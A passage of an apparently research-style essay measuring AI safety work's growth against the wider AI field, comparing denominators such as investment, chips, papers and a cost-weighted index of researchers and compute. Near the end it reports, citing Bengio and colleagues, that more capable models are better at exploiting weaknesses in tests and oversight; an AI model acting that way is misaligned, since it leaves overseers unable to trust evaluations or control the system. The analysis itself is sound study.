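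All safety work roughly kept pace with total capital spending, while technical safety fell behind it by about a quarter. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $159 billion for 2022 and $416 billion for 2025, which is 2.62 times as much. Relative to capital spending, all safety work rises by 5 percent on Vanguard's figures and falls by 1 percent on Voronoi's, and neither change is large enough to mean anything. Vanguard does not name the companies it adds up. They are probably the four largest spenders, because Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, puts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion for 2025.

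Staff at the three leading companies appears twice because nobody has published a 2022 headcount for Google's combined AI groups. Staff count is the only measure whose sign depends on a missing number in the denominator.

### Starting in 2020, 2021 or 2023

A comparison that starts in 2022 begins just before ChatGPT's release, in a year when investment was falling and a third of NeurIPS registrants attended online. Other start years are just as defensible, but McAleese made no separate estimates for them, and his year-by-year data are unreliable. The next table therefore uses his fitted rate of 21 percent a year, the lowest of the three safety growth rates, for every start year.

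safety multiple from year y to 2025 = 1.21^(2025 − y)

Each cell shows how the safety share changed between the start year and 2025. The table includes only the measures with figures for all four start years. The capital spending figures come from Vanguard's series.

| Measure of the field | From 2020 | From 2021 | From 2022 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety multiple at 21% a year* | *2.59* | *2.14* | *1.77* | *1.46* |
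| NeurIPS registrations | +124% | +39% | +3% | −9% |
| Corporate investment | −1% | +33% | −23% | −49% |
| Accepted papers, ten conferences | −11% | −12% | −24% | −22% |
| Private investment | −44% | −10% | −42% | −56% |
| Capital spending | −40% | −32% | −32% | −46% |

The result changes the most when the denominator is NeurIPS registrations. The 2020 conference was online-only and had 22,823 registrants. The official total therefore grew by only 16 percent over the next five years, and the safety share more than doubled. Measured from 2023, the share falls by 9 percent, or by 1 percent if technical safety grew at its reference rate of 26 percent a year. The rise therefore depends on starting the comparison when many people still attended online.

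Investment peaked in 2021, and measured from that year the safety share rises by a third against corporate investment instead of falling. Much of the 2021 total was acquisitions, which Stanford HAI puts at $175 billion, twice the 2024 amount and more than four times the 2020 amount. Against private investment, the share would have risen by 6 percent since 2021, because technical safety growing at 26 percent a year would have increased by a factor of 2.5 while private investment grew by a factor of 2.4. Starting from 2023, when investment was lowest, makes the falls against investment larger than those in any other column.

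Safety counts fall relative to both accepted papers and capital spending, whichever start year is used. The accepted-paper figures are slightly flawed because one of the ten conferences, NAACL, did not meet in 2020 or 2023. Leaving NAACL out of the 2025 total makes the falls from those two years a few points smaller but does not reverse them.

The start year also explains why published growth rates for capital spending differ so much. Vanguard's figures grew by 38 percent a year from 2022 to 2025 but by 64 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The second rate is much closer to the 72 percent that Epoch AI found from the second quarter of 2023.

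The comparison with chips can't start before 2022, and Epoch AI warns that its data on who owns the world's chips have weaker coverage before 2023. From the end of 2023, the published world stock grew 10.9-fold and the share fell by 87 percent, so the result for compute holds for every available start year.

The 2020 column is the least trustworthy, because the fitted curve covers fifteen years and smooths out the rapid growth of the last five. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 154 FTEs at technical organisations that existed in 2020 and 604 at those active in 2025. That is a 3.9-fold increase, compared with 2.6-fold on the fitted curve. With the higher multiple, safety's share rises by 35 percent against accepted papers and by 50 percent against corporate investment, but still falls by 16 percent against private investment.

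Even 3.9 may be too low, because the 154 uses 2025 numbers for OpenAI (15 people) and Google DeepMind (30). If the organisations in the 154 had fewer than about 130 safety researchers in total in 2020, technical safety has grown faster than private investment since then. But the 154 leaves out independent researchers, and counting them would lower the multiple. The fitted rate probably understates safety's growth since 2020, though the data are not good enough to say by how much.

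### If the 2025 headcount is too low

One of McAleese's readers inferred an undercount of 50 to 100 percent, which would put the true number of technical safety researchers in 2025 at between 900 and 1,200. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought the list lacked dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named and would add them.

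How much this matters depends on whether the 2022 count was too low as well.

| Assumed technical headcount in 2022 | Multiple if 2025 is 50% too low | Multiple if 2025 is 100% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 300, but too low by the same proportion as 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 386, from the organisations on the 2025 list | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 300, and correct | 3.0 | 4.0 |

No sign changes in the first row. The last row is the most favourable to safety. With a multiple of 3.0, the share rises against capital spending and against all five measures whose sign depended on the safety count, but it still falls by 2 percent against private investment. With a multiple of 4.0, it rises by 31 percent against private investment and by 2 percent against the staff of the three leading companies.

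Even with the headcount doubled, the share falls by 57 percent against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, 89 percent against the world stock of chips and 97 percent against training compute. To keep pace with the stock of chips, technical safety would have needed nearly 11,000 researchers in 2025, a gap too large for any plausible counting error to explain.

The last row is hard to defend, however, because the reader inferred the undercount from McAleese often finding people who had already been in the field for years. If he missed such people in 2025, he presumably missed some in 2022 too. The figure of 386 from his newer list also suggests this, although his method probably exaggerates it.

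Recent organisations are probably the easiest to miss, which is a reason to raise the multiple somewhat. Organisations founded in 2025 have only 24 FTEs on the list, compared with 83 for those founded in 2024. Another reader pointed out that McAleese compiled the list in September, before the year's last organisations opened. Young organisations also tend to be small, so these figures do not prove that any are missing.

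In the middle row, which seems the most realistic, growth in technical safety is 2.3 to 3.1, compared with 2.0 on the reference count. In that range, safety's share rises against NeurIPS submissions and is flat or rising against accepted papers and corporate investment. It could rise or fall against in-person attendance, capital spending and private investment.

### A comparison with capabilities research

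Few people who compare the growth of safety with that of the field say what they are dividing by. One commenter on McAleese's 2025 post did, comparing his figure of 21 percent annual growth for technical safety with capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful), which they thought was "growing more like 30-40% per year". They relied on a passage that cited OpenAI's tenfold growth in staff since 2021 and stated that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

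OpenAI's staff grew by 78 percent a year, and a paper count that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent a year. Neither fact implies growth of between 30 and 40 percent a year.

The passage also stated that Anthropic and DeepMind had grown more than threefold. Over four years that is at least 32 percent a year, which does fit the commenter's range. Anthropic grew much faster than that minimum, with staff increasing 2.4-fold every year according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. The commenter may have treated the companies as unusual and given more weight to the papers, but did not explain how they got from the evidence to the estimate.

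Actual counts of papers grew more slowly than the passage suggests.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI publications | 2023–2024 | 6% |
| Technical safety, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Technical safety, two estimates | 2022–2025 | 26% |
| NeurIPS main-track submissions | 2022–2025 | 27% |
| Accepted papers, ten conferences | 2022–2025 | 33% |
| All safety work | 2022–2025 | 40% |
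| Papers, as the comment cites them | doubling every two years | 41% |
| OpenAI staff, as the comment cites them | 2021–2025 | 78% |

Accepted papers at the ten conferences grew 33 percent a year, within the commenter's range of 30 to 40 percent, and took about two and a half years to double. Total AI publications are growing far more slowly. Technical safety grew 26 percent a year, a modest gap from accepted papers that disappears if one counts all safety work.

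The comparison also mixes periods, since the 21 percent comes from a curve that begins in 2010 and OpenAI's growth from one that begins in 2021. This matters little, because the organisations on McAleese's list that existed in 2021 have 264 FTEs, which gives growth of 23 percent a year from 2021 to 2025.

The commenter was right that technical safety grew more slowly than capabilities research at the leading companies, and the difference is larger than 30 to 40 percent would suggest. For AI research in general, the difference is small and depends on which papers one counts. McAleese's own estimates contradict the comment's other claim, that governance work has grown more slowly than technical safety even in the last three years. They rise from 100 to 500, or 71 percent a year. A broader definition explains some of that increase, but his fitted trend is still about 30 percent a year for non-technical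 work, compared with 21 percent for technical work.

### Safety papers as a share of all papers and of generative AI papers

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and divided the number of AI safety papers by the number of all published papers. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9 percent of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12 percent.

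Chalkidis and Søgaard's totals can be checked against those of Silva and Oduro, who counted accepted papers at the same conferences and a few others. Dividing 600 by 9 percent gives about 6,700 papers in 2022, and Chalkidis and Søgaard mention 18,000 for 2025. Silva and Oduro count 6,964 papers in 2022 and 16,519 in 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the three language conferences in their data. The totals differ by less than 10 percent in both years. With Silva and Oduro's totals, the share rises from 8.6 to 12.1 percent. The increase is between a third and two fifths with either set of totals.

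Silva and Oduro's safety share rose much faster. Their yearly counts leave 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 together. Even if all 126 appeared in 2022, the share that year was only 1.5 percent, and it more than quadrupled by 2025. The denominators are nearly the same, so the difference comes from the definition of safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard count work on discrimination and factual accuracy, which was already common in 2022. Silva and Oduro count mainly work on highly capable systems, and there was very little of that at the time.

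Chalkidis and Søgaard also counted papers on generative AI, which rose from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025. The safety papers they counted grew a little more than threefold over the same period. The number of safety papers therefore rose by a third relative to all papers but fell by about two thirds relative to generative AI papers, although both comparisons cover the same conferences and years. By the narrower definition of safety, safety papers grew at least tenfold and so at least kept up with generative AI.

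## Combining people and compute in one measure of research effort

Safety's share of the AI field is largest when the denominator counts people and smallest when it counts money or chips. Each of these measures leaves out part of what goes into research. If two labs each employ 100 researchers but one has ten times as many chips, that lab can test far more ideas, even though the headcounts are equal. Spending includes chips, but it also changes whenever pay or chip prices do.

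Either measure is a fair guide to growth while prices and the mix of people and machines stay stable, but both have changed at the leading AI companies. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 3.8-fold and its computing capacity about 17-fold, while pay rose and computing became cheaper.

### Research spending divided by a wage

Economists have faced a similar problem outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines whether each researcher produces less progress than in the past. Many industries report research budgets but not research staff, so the paper converts spending into an equivalent number of researchers.

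effective researchers = research spending / yearly pay of a skilled worker

The measure divides a research budget by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that income is $100,000, a company with a $100 million research budget has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment. As the OECD explains, the result is the number of scientists the company could hire if it spent the whole budget on pay, not a headcount.

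One advantage of the method is that it accounts for differences in talent. If a growing company has to hire less able people and pays them less, each new hire adds less to the total.

Bloom and colleagues applied the method to computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971. Using the budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, they found that effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concluded that each doubling had become about 18 times harder. The result again depended on which companies and spending they counted. Counting spending in other ways gave increases between 8-fold and 26-fold, and Intel alone gave 347-fold, because in 1971 it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Staff growth at OpenAI and Anthropic distorts estimates of the AI field's growth in the same way.

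Dividing by a wage affects the safety share when the numerator is a headcount. If the numerator and denominator are both in dollars, the wage cancels out. Private investment in AI grew 3.05-fold from 2022 to 2025, while technical safety headcount doubled. If pay per AI researcher rose by more than about 53 percent over those years, investment measured in effective researchers grew less than twofold, and the safety share rose instead of falling.

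Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the pay of graduates in general, so when AI researchers' pay rises faster than other graduates' pay, their method counts more research. Some of the extra pay may reflect greater skill. But companies have been bidding for the same few people, so much of it is probably a higher price for the same work. AI researchers' own pay would therefore be the better divisor.

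### When the money moves from salaries to chips

The method counts a dollar spent on chips the same as a dollar of salary. Unlike a headcount, it therefore rises when a lab spends more on chips, but it doesn't account for the extra compute the same money buys when chip prices fall.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, at $500,000 each | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Chips rented all year | 2,500 | 22,500 | 9.0 |
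| Rent per chip | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 |
| Spending on researchers | $50 million | $75 million | 1.5 |
| Spending on chips | $50 million | $225 million | 4.5 |
| Total spending | $100 million | $300 million | 3.0 |
| Effective researchers, at $500,000 each | 200 | 600 | 3.0 |

In the second year, the lab has 1.5 times as many people, 9 times as many chips and 3 times as many effective researchers as in the first. The last figure is too low if research effort means what the lab can do, because each dollar bought twice as much computing in the second year.

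In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how far AI systems could speed up AI research. They need the growth of research effort at AI companies, which could be calculated by dividing total research spending by a price index. But they note that no ready-made index fits, because the price of compute falls fast and wages do not.

### Weighting each input by its share of the cost

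Their alternative is to measure the growth of each input separately and average the results, weighting each by its share of research spending.

growth in effort = (staff's cost share × growth in researchers) + (compute's cost share × growth in compute)

Growth here means the change in the logarithm. With s for compute's share of the cost, the same formula in growth multiples is:

effort multiple = (researcher multiple)^(1 − s) × (compute multiple)^s

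Compute was 50 percent of the invented lab's spending in the first year and 75 percent in the second, an average of 62.5 percent.

1.5^0.375 × 9^0.625 = 4.6

Correcting total spending for prices gives the same answer. Pay did not change and rents halved, so overall prices fell to 0.5^0.625, or 0.65, of their earlier level. Spending tripled, and dividing 3 by 0.65 gives a 4.6-fold rise in research effort.

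The case for using cost shares as weights is that a sensible company moves money between researchers and compute until the last dollar brings the same benefit in either place. If compute takes 60 percent of the budget, 1 percent more compute costs 0.6 percent of the budget and so adds 0.6 percent to research effort.

A company that cannot get all the chips or people it wants has not reached that balance. Cunningham and colleagues reply that its spending still shows how much it values each input. That is a weaker claim, and a company waiting for chips probably values compute more than compute's share of its budget suggests.

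### What three AI companies spend on research

Epoch AI has split the expenses of three developers, MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, into categories. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections late in 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
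|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | n/a | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute as a share of research compute and staff | 59% or more | 75% | 72% |

The last row gives the closest available figure for compute's share of costs. It is probably too low for all three companies, because the staff costs include people who do no research. If half of MiniMax's staff costs were for research, compute's share would be 86 percent. Anthropic's share is also a minimum because Epoch AI could not separate its staff costs from its other costs. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which puts compute's share closer to two thirds.

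With a share of two thirds, the index for OpenAI from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 is:

3.8^(1/3) × 17^(2/3) = 10.3

A compute share of 59 percent would give a combined multiple of 9.2, and 85 percent would give 13.6. The uncertainty about the weights therefore matters less than the choice between counting people (3.8) and counting chips (17). A bigger worry is that the inputs are totals, so OpenAI's 17-fold growth in compute includes the chips that answer ChatGPT users, and its staff includes salespeople. If serving customers used a growing part of the compute, the combined multiple of 10.3 overstates the growth in research effort. If sales staff grew fastest, 3.8 overstates the growth in researchers.

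### How easily compute replaces researchers

Fixed weights also assume that a lab can always make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other, at a constant rate of exchange in percentage terms. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Complements are like drivers and lorries, where more of one is of little use without more of the other.

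The usual formula, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, combines the growth multiples of compute (K) and research labour (L):

effort multiple = [s × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

This formula is undefined when σ equals 1, but its limit there is the cost-weighted index. The table keeps s at two thirds and changes only σ. The first case uses OpenAI's growth over the two years. In the second, a lab gets 100 times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments, as could happen if AI systems did the work of researchers.

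| Elasticity σ | Researchers ×3.8, compute ×17 | Research labour ×100, compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 (cost-weighted index) | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| 2.58 | 11.8 | 20 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 12.6 | 34 |

When both labour and compute grow, the estimate of research effort varies about threefold across all possible elasticities of substitution between them, and much less across elasticities above 0.5. When only labour grows, the estimate varies 34-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could not raise effort by more than half.

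### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed it up without limit, or whether a shortage of chips would stop them. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and amount to 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The first version of their equation is:

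ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(pay / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the input that matters is the number of such experiments a company can run. As the models grow, each experiment needs more compute, and its cost has risen faster than researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu account for this by adding training compute to the equation, and the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that compute and researchers can't substitute for each other at all.

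The gap between the two estimates is unlikely to be due to chance. Using the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, the first is very likely above 1.2 and the second is very likely below 0.8. The estimates differ because they define the second input differently. Under the second definition, OpenAI may not have increased its research effort at all. If its largest training runs grew fivefold a year, in line with the industry trend, they grew 25-fold in two years while its compute grew 17-fold. It could then run about a third fewer full-sized experiments in 2025 than in 2023, regardless of how many people it hired.

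The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation in the second version, which accounts for much of its close fit. The assumption also fixes the number of full-sized experiments at the same value every year, although that number is the input the second version is meant to study. The first version has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute should not have changed its result if it were correct. Their headcounts come from PitchBook and include staff who do no research.

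No firmer estimate seems to have appeared since. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model from October, assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, but that elasticity describes how different research tasks combine, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Asking about ten times the compute would work better, because the answer would depend more on how easily compute substitutes for labour. If compute is two thirds of costs, doubling it would raise effort by a factor of 1.5 at an elasticity of substitution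 of 0.5 and by 1.67 with perfect substitutes, and few managers could tell those apart. With ten times the compute, the factors would be 2.5 and 7.

### AI agents as research labour

Researchers at AI companies now hand much of their work to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

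At $2,400 a day, the list price comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. McAleese's upper estimate of what a company pays for one safety researcher, including overheads, is also $600,000. OpenAI's average pay in 2022 was roughly $200,000. The AI costs OpenAI less than the list price. At the 40 percent gross margin that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic, $600,000 of AI would cost about $360,000 to supply.

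The bill rose from $14 a day in late March to more than $600 by mid-August, according to the investor Tunguz. Fortune (2026) also reported the August figure. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend for Epoch AI. The heaviest users spend far more than the median, up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

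For a researcher who costs $600,000 a year, agents made up less than 1 percent of the combined cost of researcher and agents in March and half of it by November. A headcount leaves out the agents. This hardly mattered until early 2026, so it has little effect on comparisons that end in 2025, but any series that continues into 2026 will miss a large part of the labour at the companies that use agents most.

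But dollars do not measure how much work the agents do. Tunguz reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent workdays for every eight-hour human shift. If each agent workday counted as a person's day, 100 researchers would count as 414. That overstates the agents' work, since OpenAI's agents finished only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models. The amount of text agents produce is an even less reliable measure. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

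Survey estimates are smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite one survey where technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and another where Anthropic's staff said about 4 times. They consider the second figure very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) argues that AI has credibly begun to speed up its own development, but that it is hard to tell by how much. Tests of AI on research tasks often lack a human score for comparison, and many of the tasks are much simpler than work on the most advanced models.

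Cunningham and colleagues add the compute that runs agents to the index as a third input with its own cost share. This avoids counting the same chips as both workers and equipment. It also keeps an input with a small cost share from dominating the result. If the compute for agents grew 100-fold while its share of research costs rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, the average share would be about 5 percent, and research effort would be multiplied by 100^0.05, or 1.26. No company has published the share of its research costs that goes to compute for agents. The nearest figure is OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

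The index still values an agent at what it costs. If a better model does twice the work on the same chips, the amount of compute is unchanged, so Cunningham and colleagues add an adjustment for the model's ability. The size of this adjustment is uncertain because they infer it from two separate studies of older models.

### The combined measure applied to safety

Calculating safety's share of combined research effort requires the same index for safety work, which depends on how much the compute used by safety researchers has grown. Nobody publishes that figure. The table shows what three possible values would imply for the two years to the end of 2025, when the number of technical safety researchers grew about 1.6-fold and OpenAI's index rose 10.3-fold. Compute's share of the index is two thirds in all three cases.

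| Growth in compute for safety research | Growth in safety effort | Change relative to OpenAI's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold, so the same per researcher | 1.6 | −85% |
| 17-fold, like OpenAI's total | 7.7 | −25% |
| 26-fold | 10.3 | none |

Safety's compute would have had to grow about one and a half times as much as OpenAI's to make up for slower hiring. If compute and researchers cannot replace each other at all, extra chips would not have helped, and the share fell by 58 percent in all three cases.

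OpenAI is a demanding comparison because its staff grew much faster than the field. By most counts, the number of people in the field grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 from 2022 to 2025, close to the 2.0 for technical safety. When safety is compared with the whole field, the researcher part of the index therefore nearly cancels, and the result depends almost entirely on whether safety's share of research compute rose or fell.

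The two-thirds weight may also be wrong for safety. It comes from companies that train very large models. Many safety researchers work at non-profits and universities, study small models or do theory, and spend most of their budgets on salaries. For a group that uses almost no compute, the index is just its headcount.

Agents could widen the gap between these groups and the companies. Giving all 600 technical safety researchers $2,400 of AI use a day would cost $360 million a year at list prices, or 65 percent of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. An AI company's own safety team can get the same compute at cost, if its managers allow it.

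Epoch AI's breakdown covers one period for each company, so it shows the cost shares but not how they have changed. No leading developer separates researchers' pay from other salaries, or the chips that run agents from those that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on each research input, which would supply most of these missing figures. Calculating safety's share would also require splitting each amount between safety and other research.

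## Which measure suits which question

Only one of the common questions about safety and the AI field requires a combined index of people and compute. Two others call for a simpler fraction, and one requires no fraction.

| Question | What to count | What to divide it by |
|---|---|---|
| Is safety research keeping pace with capability? | Safety research effort | Research effort aimed at capability |
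| Are researchers turning towards safety? | New researchers who choose safety | All new AI researchers at the same career stage |
| Is another person or dollar valuable? | Total safety effort | Nothing |
| Is a company or government meeting its target? | Safety spending, as the target defines it | The base that the target names |

### Keeping pace with capability

People who ask whether safety is keeping pace usually fear that AI systems will become dangerous before researchers learn to control them. The denominator should therefore be the research that makes systems more capable. The best candidate is the combined index for the leading developers, limited as far as possible to research staff and research compute.

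Even the right share is hard to interpret, because a constant share does not guarantee a constant risk. The economic model in Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, makes this clear. One part of the economy produces ordinary consumption goods, C. The other produces safety goods, H, such as laboratory protection or work on AI safety. The yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation depends on both totals:

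risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the risk responds to growth in consumption. If ε is 1.5, 1 percent more consumption raises the risk by about 1.5 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly the risk responds to safety goods.

If society always assigns the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety, C and H grow at the same rate in the long run. When both grow by a factor of k, the risk changes by a factor of k^ε / k^β, or k^(ε − β). If β is larger than ε, the risk falls towards zero. If they are equal, the risk settles at a constant level, which makes a catastrophe certain given enough time. If ε is larger, the risk keeps rising.

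The table sets β to 1 and varies ε.

| ε | Risk after C and H both double | Growth in H that keeps risk level if C triples | Change in H relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 1.7-fold | −42% |
| 1 | unchanged | 3-fold | none |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 5.2-fold | +73% |

Nobody appears to have measured ε or β for AI, but the growth of safety work and of the whole field can be used to calculate a break-even ratio between them. Technical safety headcount doubled between 2022 and 2025, while private investment grew 3.05-fold. If those two series stood for H and C, the risk would have risen unless ε was below 0.62 times β. With the world stock of chips in place of investment, the break-even ratio is only 0.19. Using headcount for H is crude, because H in the model is the output of safety work, which also depends on earlier discoveries, so doubling the headcount may produce more or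 less than double the output.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, which borrows this formula to study AI takeover and extinction, notes that other formulas could replace it. The later paper titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a simpler one. In that formula, a society can consume at most A, its level of technology. It chooses to consume a fraction x of that and gives up the rest to lower the risk, for example by banning dangerous production methods.

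risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Let x be the share of its possible consumption that a society consumes. If x stays fixed, better technology always raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this into their model to concede that technology may have made the world more dangerous so far. Suppose α is half of β and technology doubles. To keep the risk the same, x has to fall to 0.71 of its old value. A society that consumed 90 percent of what it could must then consume 64 percent, so its sacrifice for safety rises from 10 to 36 percent.

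In this model, a planner who weighs consumption against survival accepts rising risk early on, when people are poor and gain a lot from new technology. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner diverts a growing share of consumption to safety and the risk eventually falls. On this account, a small safety share at an early stage is not necessarily a mistake, but a share that stayed small as the technology advanced would be a bad sign.

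In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero, because growth brings protective technology sooner and makes society more willing to pay for safety. If that held for AI, faster capability research would have some safety benefits. However, their 2024 argument for acceleration depends on all technologies speeding up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up but protective measures arrive no sooner, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. AI capability research looks more like that example than like growth across all technologies, which is a good reason to compare safety with capability in particular.

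### Researchers turning towards safety

The denominator should count people, not money or chips, when the question is what people choose to work on. Dividing the total number of safety researchers by the total number of AI researchers does this, but the ratio changes slowly because most people in both groups chose their field years ago.

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 200 of whom work on safety. Each year 1,500 people join, and until now 2 percent of them have chosen safety. This year 5 percent do. New entrants are choosing safety two and a half times as often, but safety's share of the whole field rises only from 2.0 to 2.4 percent. Using new entrants as the denominator shows the full change in the first year.

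The two groups of entrants should also be at the same career stage. A graduate student can switch topics more easily than a professor with a laboratory and a grant. If one count includes students on short safety fellowships and the other includes only people with doctorates, growth in fellowships will look like a shift in AI researchers' interests toward safety.

The Taulbee Survey comes close to what is needed, and the departments it surveys could also report whether each new PhD's job is in safety. Conference records could instead show how many of the people who published their first NeurIPS paper in a given year worked on a safety paper. Counting authors avoids a weakness of publication shares like those in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, where one prolific researcher can outweigh several others.

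Job counts depend on both what people want and what employers offer. If 500 graduates apply for 50 safety jobs, only 50 appear in the count as turning towards safety. A survey of what graduates applied for would measure their interest separately from hiring.

### The value of another person or dollar

Donors and people choosing careers often look at safety's share of the field, but the usual argument for joining a small field depends on its absolute size. The first researchers take the most promising problems, and later ones get what is left. Aschenbrenner's model includes a version of this:

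new safety ideas per year = S^λ × B^φ

S is the number of scientists working on safety, and B is the stock of ideas they already have. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and when it is below 1, each extra scientist adds less than the one before. If λ is one half, doubling the number of scientists from 300 to 600 cuts the contribution of one more by 29 percent, for a given stock of ideas. The formula doesn't include the size of the rest of the AI field, so for a given S and B, an extra safety scientist would add the same amount whether 100,000 people or a million worked on AI.

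Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't require a government to know what share of AI spending goes to safety. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes because the protection is worth more than it costs, even without giving special weight to future generations.

The best reply is that the amount of safety work needed grows with the field. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) argues that larger models are more complex to interpret, and that more capable ones are better at exploiting weaknesses in tests and oversight. A group of 600 researchers that could keep up with the models of 2022 might be far too small for those of 2026.

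Aschenbrenner's risk formula can show how much this reply changes. One more unit of safety goods lowers the risk by about β × risk / H, so it is worth more when the risk is higher and less when more safety is already in place. Every row below assumes that C triples, H doubles and β is 1, so safety shrinks by a third relative to C.

| ε | Risk | Value of one more unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 times | 0.43 times |
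| 1 | 1.5 times | 0.75 times |
| 1.5 | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 4.5 times | 2.25 times |

The same fall in the share comes with a lower value in two rows and a higher value in the other two. A constant share is no better a guide to value. If ε equals β and both totals double, the risk stays the same, but one more unit of safety is worth half as much.

Gan assumes a strong form of the reply in his baseline model. In it, how fast a company learns about safety depends on the share of compute it assigns to safety, not the amount. A company that doubles its compute and keeps a 5 percent safety share learns no faster. Returns still diminish, so raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan also tried versions where safety research benefits from the total growth in compute. His ranking of ways to divide compute barely changed, but it is little help in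 estimating what one more dollar is worth.

A donor should start with the absolute amount of safety work, then ask how much more dangerous AI has become. The field's growth is some evidence of that increase, but direct evidence of what the systems can do is better.

### A third of which budget?

Spending targets are the only case in which the analyst does not choose the denominator. The company or government that sets a target has to name the denominator, and that choice can change the required sum severalfold.

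Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budget on safety and ethical use, which they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". A third would equal capability funding only if capabilities also got about a third and the rest went elsewhere, so they may have meant the comparison loosely. They count a broad range of work towards that share, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, robustness, reducing bias, and defences against attacks that use AI. They cite estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications at the time were on safety.

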